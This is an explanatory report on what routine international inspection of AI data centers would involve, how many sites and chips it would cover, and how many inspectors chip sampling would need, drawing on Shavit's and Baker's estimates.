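# The Cost and Workload of Routinely Inspecting the World's AI Data Centers

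## What would a routine inspection of an AI data center involve?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Some researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or oversee the largest AI projects, and a state that signed one would want to know whether the others were complying. One way to check is routine inspection, meaning regular visits to the sites each state has declared, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it at chemical plants. The cost of inspecting AI data centers would depend first on what the inspectors do on site.

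Nobody routinely inspects AI data centers today, and no treaty provides for an international body to do so. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to open an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. That same week he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Inside the United States, six companies have promised under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Those auditors will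 examine the safety of models, and none of the published commitments includes counting chips.

Schemes for inspecting AI data centers exist only as proposals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines an International AI Agency that would grow out of existing government institutes in five phases, the last being trial data center inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter scheme in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

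### What the building contains, and why inspectors would look at chips

The unit that matters is the AI chip, a processor built for training or running AI models. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit for adding up chips of different computing power. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight of these chips and draws up to about 10 kilowatts. Servers slide into racks, which are metal cabinets about two meters tall that hold perhaps four such servers each. Nvidia's newer designs pack 72 chips into a single liquid-cooled rack that can weigh more than a tonne. Racks stand in rows in large rooms called data halls, and fast network cables connect them so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Transformers, backup batteries and generators around the halls supply the power, and chillers or cooling towers carry the heat away.

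A hypothetical site with 100,000 H100s would hold 12,500 servers in a little over 3,000 racks, and the servers alone would draw up to about 130 megawatts.

Agreements would focus on chips because chips are the part of AI that an outsider can count. A model's code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) fit on a few disks and can be copied quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think verification is practical because chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. They put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Few companies make chips, too. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that controls nuclear exports.

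Scher and Thiergart (2024) go further in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and would prioritize tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many data centers, so the size of any single building matters less than it used to, and a covert site may be hard to spot anyway.

Chips are only a proxy for the capability of the models, which is what the proposers worry about. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. An agreement with a fixed threshold would therefore let more capable models through every year, while lowering the threshold to compensate would bring more and smaller sites under inspection.

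### A visit from notice to report

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors would examine at a data center. They would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, check that the site's total computing power stays under the agreed limit and that only approved chip models are in use, and look for signs of tampering. They would also read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. The list does not give an order for a visit, but it would probably be similar to that of an OPCW inspection, in which, according to the paper, the team tours the site, draws up a detailed plan, inspects the plant and then reviews its records.

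**Notice.** The inspecting body tells the host, meaning the state and the operator of the site, that a team is coming. A proposed US–Saudi nuclear deal permits inspections with as little as two hours' notice, though only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice matters for data centers because servers are easy to move. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which weigh roughly 16 tonnes in total and fit on one truck. With a week's warning, a dishonest host could drive undeclared chips away or borrow chips from elsewhere to replace missing ones. Very short notice also has drawbacks, since the agency must keep inspectors within reach of the site and the operator cannot plan around inspections.

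When the inspectors arrive, they show their credentials and the host examines their instruments, because an outside laptop or camera is a security risk in a building full of customers' data. Staff give a safety briefing, since data halls are loud and carry high voltages.

At the opening meeting, the operator presents its current declaration, which states how many chips of each model the site holds, where they are, what has changed since the last visit, and which machines are away for repair. The two sides then agree on where the inspectors may go. Wasil and colleagues expect this access to be limited, enough to establish that no forbidden training run is under way but not enough to reveal exactly what the chips are working on.

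Inspectors walk through the building and compare it with the declared floor plan. The IAEA calls its version of this design information verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar check to make sure that a data center has no hidden room containing an undeclared cluster. Inspectors can also check the site's electricity use, since undeclared chips still draw power. This check is imprecise, however, because at the imaginary 100,000-chip site, a one percent error in the power reading is enough to hide 1,000 chips.

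**Chips.** Next the team picks chips at random and checks their serial numbers. The check has to run in both directions. Inspectors pick numbers from the declared list and ask to see those chips, which catches chips that have left the site. They also pick positions in the hall and look for those chips' numbers on the list, which catches chips that the host never declared. Random sampling keeps the job manageable because a modest number of checks can expose a large discrepancy with high probability.

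The workload depends heavily on how inspectors read the chips' serial numbers. A server's management software can report them in seconds while the machine keeps running, but the host controls that software and could make it report false ones. Reading the numbers off the hardware generally requires shutting the server down and opening it. An agreement between states that distrust each other would probably need a mix of both methods.

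**Seals and cameras.** The IAEA puts uniquely identified, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and inspectors check them on later visits for signs that somebody has opened a container. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes putting tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's in data centers and having inspectors check them on site. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors install cameras after an initial count, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. A camera on the loading dock would also record chips being moved by the truckload, and inspectors would not need to recount a rack whose seal was intact. Seals are awkward to use in data centers, though, because technicians have to replace failed servers, so even an honest operator would routinely break seals and have to account for each one.

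Before leaving, the inspectors go through their findings with the host, who can explain discrepancies on the spot. A mismatched serial number may mean that a chip was smuggled, or that a technician replaced a faulty part and forgot to update the list. The inspectors record any unresolved discrepancies in a closing report, and officials at their headquarters decide whether to ask for more information or a second visit.

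Routine inspections cover only declared sites. Finding undeclared sites relies on satellites, customs records, informants and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that follow a suspected breach. The costs of that search are separate.

### Four kinds of cost

A visit like this has four costs: staff time, travel, equipment, and the host's lost time and output. Staff time includes preparation and writing-up as well as the days in the data hall. Travel covers fares and lodging, and equipment ranges from seals and cameras to the devices that read chips. The inspecting body would normally pay for the first three.

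Inspections burden the data center's operator in ways that are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the inspection agency's budget. The operator must supply escorts for the inspectors and technicians to open the servers. Chips that inspectors want to examine may have to stop running. Because a large training job runs thousands of chips in lockstep, losing one server can interrupt the whole job.

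Staff time is usually measured in inspector-days, where one inspector-day is one inspector working for one day. The total depends on whether travel is counted. Four inspectors who spend three days at a site use 12 inspector-days, or 20 if each also spends a day flying out and a day flying home. For a one-day visit, the totals are 4 and 12. Combining visits narrows the gap. Three neighboring sites, inspected for one day each, take 20 inspector-days including travel if the team visits them in one trip, and 36 if it flies home each time. An estimate that doesn't state whether it includes travel could therefore be off by a factor of three, apart from any disagreement about how many chips to check. Agencies also count inspection days differently. The IAEA counts the calendar days that inspectors spend on verification in the field, which matches neither total exactly.

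### Counting chips and checking what they computed

Nearly everything in the visit described so far is meant to confirm that the declared chips exist, are where the host placed them, and are the only ones present. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start on this immediately, given physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it is labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously.

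Counting the chips does not show what they have been used for. Many proposals would restrict training (building a model) above some compute threshold, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), but leave inference (running a finished model for its users) alone. The same chips do both, and Scher and Thiergart describe a way to tell the two uses apart, called "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of the jobs each chip has run, and inspectors check whether it is accurate. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

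A strict threshold makes that last step much more expensive, apart from its effect on how many sites are covered. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If an H100 sustains about 10^15 operations a second, roughly half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, such a run takes about 280,000 chip-hours. The imaginary site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the whole site could finish the run in under three hours, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of the month's chip-hours to rule it out. At 10^26 FLOP, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny, the run would use nearly 40 percent of the month's chip-hours, and even a rough register would reveal it.

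Testing the register is hard. One method is to re-run a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results, but the jobs contain trade secrets, so the re-runs need a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Sorting jobs by outward signs such as power use is less intrusive, but they think it is probably too easy for a determined state to fool. They are more hopeful about limiting the network connections between groups of chips. A cluster of 128 chips with very little bandwidth to the outside can still serve users, but it cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could then check the cabling instead of how the chips are used, without access to the operator's code.

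Until such measures are in place, visits alone may not be enough. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, then reduce the number of inspections as tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips took over. Keeping one inspector on duty every day of the year takes 365 inspector-days, compared with 12 for the three-day visit by a team of four. Round-the-clock cover in three shifts takes 1,095. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level audit scale by Brundage and colleagues whose top level adds destructive testing of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues judge that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Most published cost estimates cover counting chips but not checking how they are used, so they are closer to a minimum than to the full cost of any agreement that limits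 training.

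## How many data centers and chips would be covered?

The number of sites to inspect depends mainly on the smallest site an agreement covers. If it covered only sites with the capacity of at least 100,000 H100s, there would probably be one or two hundred. Nobody has counted the sites with the capacity of at least 1,000 H100s, so there could be anywhere from several hundred to tens of thousands. Researchers measure capacity in H100-equivalents because a site with newer, faster chips can reach a limit with far fewer of them.

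### Counting the buildings

The widest counts include data centers of every kind, most of which have little to do with AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100s. Pilz and Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that between 335 and 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They thought this range was probably too low, since it missed companies' private data centers and many Chinese ones. It also predates most of the AI building boom, and it counts buildings that could power that many AI chips, whether or not they contain any.

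Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. According to its *Methodology*, the group finds sites through news reports and company announcements, then confirms each one with satellite images and building permits. Large cooling units and rows of backup generators usually reveal an AI data center.

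As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. An inspectorate that began with this list would therefore miss about half of the capacity. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and most began operating in 2024 or later. Epoch generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts when complete, though the threshold is lower outside the United States, and some listed sites are still under construction.

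*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a longer list, a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Here, a supercomputer is a cluster of chips that can work as one machine. A single campus can hold several, so 500 clusters could mean fewer than 500 sites to visit.

### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten also take three chip figures from Epoch AI: 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of them traced to an owner, and 15 percent of the total in facilities Epoch has identified. These figures need some correction.

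The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that only about 16 million of those were running, because chips take weeks or months to install. The 15 percent figure has a different base and dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI was tracking 13 large American sites that held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The current figure is the 46 percent above.

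The world's AI computing capacity also grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. About 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026. Epoch's site list allows a rough check. Its five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the other sites are similar, all 99 hold about 17 million, and if that is 46 percent of the total, about 37 million are running worldwide. This fits the first estimate well, given the several months of growth between the two, but Epoch's confidence interval would allow anything from 22 to 57 million.

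Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Inspectors would want to know about retired chips, because a working chip recorded as scrapped is easy to hide.

The inspectors' workload depends on the number of physical chips, though, and the ratio of chips to H100-equivalents has changed a lot. Epoch AI lists sales of about 1.75 million AI chips in the first quarter of 2024, with a total capacity of about 920,000 H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google chips with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. Two sites of equal capacity could therefore differ almost fivefold in the number of chips to count. An agreement could set its limits in H100-equivalents, but its declarations would have to list physical chips.

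The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, so the same rack holds 36 superchips or 72 processors. Epoch warns that industry sources often mix up the two counts, so even an honest declaration could be off by a factor of two.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records which company holds the chips but not where they are, and American cloud companies often build abroad, so inspectors could not locate chips from ownership alone. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch could not trace to a named company, it assigned 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That remainder could fill ten sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch's Chinese total leaves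 out smuggled chips.

### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a slightly higher estimate for China of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or an eighth of the world's total. But that estimate includes capacity that Chinese companies rent over the internet, and inspectors in China would not find any rented chips that are in other countries.

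Ownership is almost as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An inspectorate could therefore cover most of the world's capacity by agreeing on access rules, badge procedures and the format of declarations with five companies.

The largest single site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI put it at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026. The city of San Diego, by comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average. The next four sites belong to Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. Together, the five sites hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, or around 13 percent of the world's running stock if that stock is 37 million.

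These numbers go out of date quickly. Only weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts and ranked it second, behind the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. The change may reflect new equipment that SpaceXAI switched on or better evidence that Epoch obtained. If the site is changing this fast, a yearly declaration could be useless within a month or two.

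Many American sites are clustered in a few states, which would make inspection trips cheaper. Epoch's list has 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Iowa and Nebraska. Together, these five states account for more than a third of the list.

The imbalance between countries could cause political trouble. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is between 80,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement with a threshold of 100,000 might exempt this Chinese site while sending inspectors to dozens of American ones. A threshold of 10,000 would be easier to present as equal treatment, though most visits would still be in the United States.

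### What counts as one site

Epoch counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), share an owner or operator, and run AI hardware. The buildings need not share a network.

A different rule would give a very different count. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project that supplies OpenAI, is one site on Epoch's list. Epoch's power figures for the whole campus and for a single building imply that it has about eight buildings, each with roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents. If an agreement counted buildings, Abilene alone would be about eight sites, each above a limit of 100,000. Rules based on ownership can also split up a single location. While studying Meta's data center in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, Epoch also found Amazon and Microsoft sites there. Epoch's definition makes these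 three sites, although one team of inspectors could visit them all on the same trip.

Epoch's definition is about right for planning visits, because a team can cover buildings a few kilometers apart in one trip, but it is too loose for a treaty. Under a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents, an operator with 18,000 could avoid declaring any by putting half in a second building 11 kilometers away or transferring half to a subsidiary. An agreement would need to fix the distance within which buildings count as one site and count the chips of related companies together. It would also need a rule for buildings whose operators rent space to many customers, each of whom may own only a few servers. The simplest rule would make the building's operator declare everything in it.

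The number of sites is only a rough guide to the work, because a campus of eight halls takes longer to walk through than one hall, even if each counts as one site.

### What each threshold would cover

The table below shows what is known about the number of sites at four possible thresholds. The last column gives an upper limit based on the chip stock. If Epoch's 99 sites hold about 17 million of 37 million H100-equivalents, the other 20 million could fill at most 200 more sites of 100,000, or 2,000 sites of 10,000. The true numbers must be lower, since some of those chips are in sites much larger than the threshold. But the limits would roughly double if Epoch's coverage were at the low end of its range.

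| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Published count of sites | What the count includes | Ceiling from the chip stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | No full count; Epoch AI lists 99 | AI sites only, some of them smaller or unfinished | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Data centers of all kinds, estimated in 2023 | About 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | No count; between 335 and 30,000 | Data centers of all kinds | About 20,000 |
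| 16 | 0.02 MW | No count | Nothing published | About 1.3 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten give a narrower range for the third row, 1,325 to 30,000, but their lower figure is the high end of the estimate for 10 megawatts. The low end, 335, is the safer lower bound.

The bottom row comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Their draft agreement would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, which a university department might keep in a closet. Inspectors could not regularly visit every site that small. The agreement would instead make owners move their chips into monitored facilities, so the number of sites to inspect would depend on how many of those facilities the coalition approved.

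Other proposals would regulate quite small sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in eight of them, four of which give a figure. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license above 10^17 operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require one above 10^18. Epoch rates an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so these thresholds equal roughly 50 and 500 H100-equivalents. They determine which sites would need a license, but not how often inspectors would have to visit.

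### Why training across several sites lowers the threshold

Companies train their largest models in a few very large data centers because fast connections between chips make training efficient. Scher and Thiergart expect this to continue as long as nobody restricts frontier development. If states banned large training runs, however, a state that wanted to cheat would avoid inspected sites and divide the run among smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part. They conclude that monitoring even relatively small data centers may be necessary against a well-resourced state.

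How small depends on the size of the forbidden run. The next table shows how long a single site would need to complete runs of three sizes, again assuming 10^15 operations per second for each H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations, while Miotti and Aguirre would both ban runs above 10^27.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
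| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

On these numbers, a threshold of 100,000 chips fails even if runs are not split between sites, unless the training limit is very high. An uninspected site just under the threshold could finish a 10^26 run in less than two weeks. A threshold of 10,000 would not prevent split runs, because three uninspected sites of 5,000 chips could complete the same run in about 11 weeks if the links between them caused no delay. If slow links wasted half of the sites' capacity, the run would take 22 weeks, or six sites could finish it in 11. With a training limit of 10^24, a threshold of 1,000 would let a single uninspected site break the agreement in 12 days, which explains why Scher and colleagues set thresholds as low as 16 chips.

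### The case for covering only the largest clusters

The main argument for a high threshold is that a low one may be unenforceable. Inspectors can check small sites that a state declares, but they also need some assurance that it has no undeclared ones, which are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. At around 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data center uses the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 it fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents. If so, a threshold of 1,000 would mostly add visits in honest states, while a cheating state could leave its small sites undeclared.

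Cost is another reason to limit the number of sites covered. Epoch's 99 sites hold about half of the world's capacity, and the other half may be spread over thousands of places, so each additional visit would cover less capacity. Many of the extra visits would probably be to sites that nobody suspects of anything. Epoch estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Some of the rest runs recommendation systems, such as those that choose what Instagram users see.

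Even with a high threshold, inspectors would have some work at small sites, because a state could declare 4,000 chips and hold 40,000. Scher and Thiergart note that exempting a data center for having few AI chips would involve self-reporting and physical inspections to confirm the number.

The argument about hidden sites would also weaken over time if the parties registered every new chip at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think the concentrated supply chain makes this feasible. A state would then find it hard to fill a secret site with anything but old chips, which quickly become a small share of total capacity. Epoch notes that at recent growth rates, the last two years' shipments make up a large majority of it. A sensible agreement might therefore start with a threshold of about 10,000 chips, which satellite monitoring can roughly enforce, and lower it once registered chips make up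 most of the total. The starting threshold works reasonably well for a training limit of 10^27 operations, since a site with 10,000 chips would need three years to break it, and a cheating state would have to coordinate many such sites to finish sooner.

It does not work for a limit of 10^24, where the only workable approach is to move the chips, as Scher and colleagues chose to do. Moving them would be disruptive and expensive for the owners, but it would leave inspectors with much less work. If every AI chip now running were in a facility of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, there would be at most about 370 sites.

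## How many chips must be checked, and how many inspectors would that take?

Inspectors could not check every chip. By the estimate above, about 37 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide. If each were one chip that took an hour to check, checking them all once would take about 23,000 inspectors a full year. Inspectors would instead check a random sample, whose size would depend on how many chips a violation involves and how sure they want to be of finding at least one of them.

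### The sampling rule

Suppose a data center declares 1,000 chips but has secretly sold 50 of them and put dummies in their place. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 95 percent chance of missing the dummies. The chance of missing them twice in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. After ten picks it is 60 percent, and after 45 it drops just below 10 percent. So 45 checks give the inspector a 90 percent chance of finding at least one dummy, and one is enough to start an investigation.

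In general, if M of N chips are in violation, the number of random checks (s) needed to find at least one with probability p is:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90 percent chance of catching a small violation, inspectors must check about 2.3 × N/M chips. Raising the chance to 99 percent only doubles that number. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses the same formula and notes that it slightly overstates the number of checks because it allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice.

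The workload depends on the share of chips in violation, so a site with 100,000 chips and 5,000 dummies also needs only 45 checks. If just 50 are dummies, the inspector needs about 4,600 checks. Estimating the workload therefore requires first deciding how small a violation the inspectors have to catch.

### Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) defines the violation as a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It proposes that each chip's built-in software save, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the model then in the chip's memory. An inspector who later examines the chip reads the fingerprints, and the developer has to produce training records that account for them. Inspecting one chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

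Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to check in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

This formula is the sampling rule with two additions. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP a chip performs per day, and T is the length of the run in days, so the run needs H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C, the total number of chips, gives the share of chips in violation, which was M/N in the simple rule.

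The first addition, the term with e, is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one fingerprint. It depends on f, the logging rate, and Tm, the monitoring period in days. Inspectors also aim to catch the run within Tm days of its end. If a chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average and the monitoring period is 30 days, the chance is 95 percent. The second addition is the factor Tm/T, which reduces the size of each round of checks because a run that lasts several monitoring periods goes through several rounds.

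Shavit's headline estimate assumes that several more years of chip production have brought the world's total to 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors must have a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Such a run would occupy about 1,270 of the chips for 30 days, or one in every 7,900. Inspectors would need to check about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, which gives 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

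As long as the monitoring period is no longer than the run, the number of checks needed per year is about 2.4 times the number of forbidden runs that all the chips together could complete in a year. Shavit's 10 million chips could complete about 96,000 such runs a year. The number of checks is inversely proportional to the training limit, so a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many checks. Koopmanschap and Barten make the more general point that enforcement becomes more expensive as the threshold falls.

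The number of physical chips doesn't affect the number of checks either, because only their combined computing power matters. Thirty million H100s would need the same number of checks as Shavit's 10 million faster chips. This holds only if inspectors pick each chip with a probability proportional to its speed. If every chip were equally likely to be picked, a cheat would use the fastest ones, because a training run would need fewer of them.

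Shavit also looked at ways to avoid being caught by the sampling. A cheater could use fewer chips for longer, but those chips would go through more rounds of checks, so even stretching a run to 100 times its original length would lower the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time would make detection more likely. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Inspectors can counter this by treating all the world's chips as one stock, as the 232,000 figure already does.

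The estimate is somewhat optimistic because Shavit's 90 percent confidence applies to runs that reach twice the limit. A fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Catching smaller breaches with the same confidence would require halving H, which doubles the number of checks to about 460,000 a year.

### Can one inspector check 1,000 chips a year?

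Shavit gives no calculation behind the figure of 1,000, saying only that it is most plausible if the chips come to a central location. An inspector who works 200 days a year and spends half of them on site would have to check ten chips on each of those days to reach 1,000 a year.

The checks would be easy if inspectors could trust the serial numbers that the host's software reports, but Shavit's full check has three steps: confirming the serial number, reading the fingerprints and looking for signs of tampering with the chip. The last step usually means shutting down a server and opening it. If two inspectors working together handle six servers a day, that is three per inspector, or 300 a year. At that rate, the 232,000 checks would need about 770 inspectors.

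Opening a server exposes all eight of its chips, but they have usually been working on the same job. Checking all eight is therefore only slightly more likely to reveal a forbidden run than checking one.

Inspectors could check chips faster if the chips were brought to a laboratory, since they would not have to travel or wait for technicians. If a pair could check twelve chips a day on 200 days a year, each inspector would check 1,200 a year. So 1,000 a year per inspector is a reasonable guess for a laboratory, but probably three times too high for inspectors in the field.

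*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a scheme for enforcing American export controls by calling in chips. Officials would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline is short so that a chip that has left the country cannot get back in time. An international agency would need its own receiving points, with secure storage and staff who can spot a replica or a swapped serial number.

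Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to burden owners much, because data centers already replace broken chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. This reasoning holds only if inspectors call in few chips. Shavit's scheme would check 2.3 percent of all chips every year, about five times that replacement rate.

The 232 inspectors would only check chips. Other staff would have to keep the chip list up to date, organize the visits and compare the fingerprints with training records.

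### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker asked whether inspecting AI chips would cost much more than the nuclear inspections states already accept, and compared the two on three measures. The third, output lost while facilities are idle, is one of the operators' costs.

The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker found estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centers worldwide, presumably far fewer of which held cutting-edge AI chips. An inspectorate that carried out as many inspections as the IAEA could have visited each large data center at least a few times a year.

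An agreement covering only the largest sites, those with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would apply to at most about 300 sites. At 2,900 inspections a year, each could be visited nearly ten times. The same number of inspections would allow one or two visits a year to each of 2,100 possible sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one visit about every seven years to each of 20,000 possible sites with 1,000. Baker suggested that states could keep the number of sites manageable by authorizing only a limited number of AI data centers.

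The second measure is the number of items inspectors examine, relative to the size of the world economy. IAEA inspectors check about 25,000 seals a year. They also take inventories at most of the roughly 700 facilities under safeguards. Baker assumed 250 items at each of 560 facilities, or 140,000 items, which brings the IAEA's total to about 165,000 a year. For AI, Baker imagined 2.5 billion chips and a violation that used 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. A 90 percent chance of detecting it would take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year, or about a third to 3.5 times the IAEA's total.

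Baker deliberately chose a very high number, 2.5 billion chips. Even at $1,000 each, they would cost $2.5 trillion, about as much as the world spends on research and development. If the number of chips doubled again, so would the number of checks, but Baker argued that the world economy would have to grow roughly in step to pay for the chips. At the H100's release price of $34,000, given in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2.5 billion chips would cost $85 trillion, most of a year's world output.

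The weak point of these figures is that they treat all items as equal. Opening a server takes far longer than looking at a seal, so checking the same number of items could take several times as much work. Baker described all the figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations and warned against reading them as robust predictions.

### The same formulas with today's chips

Both estimates date from 2023, and the stock of chips is much larger now. The table below applies both formulas to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and to the 37 million that are probably running now. All the figures assume a 90 percent chance of detection. Those from Shavit's formula also assume a 30-day window and 10^15 operations per second for each H100-equivalent. The last column still assumes 1,000 checks per inspector.

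| Violation to be caught | Formula | Checks a year, 20.2 million | Checks a year, 37 million | Inspectors, 37 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10^24 FLOP | Shavit | 1.5 million | 2.8 million | 2,800 |
| Run of 10^25 FLOP | Shavit | 155,000 | 283,000 | 283 |
| Run of 10^26 FLOP | Shavit | 15,400 | 28,000 | 28 |
| Run of 10^27 FLOP | Shavit | 1,500 | 2,800 | 3 |
| 10,000 chips for a year | Baker | 4,650 | 8,500 | 9 |
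| 100,000 chips for a year | Baker | 460 | 850 | 1 |

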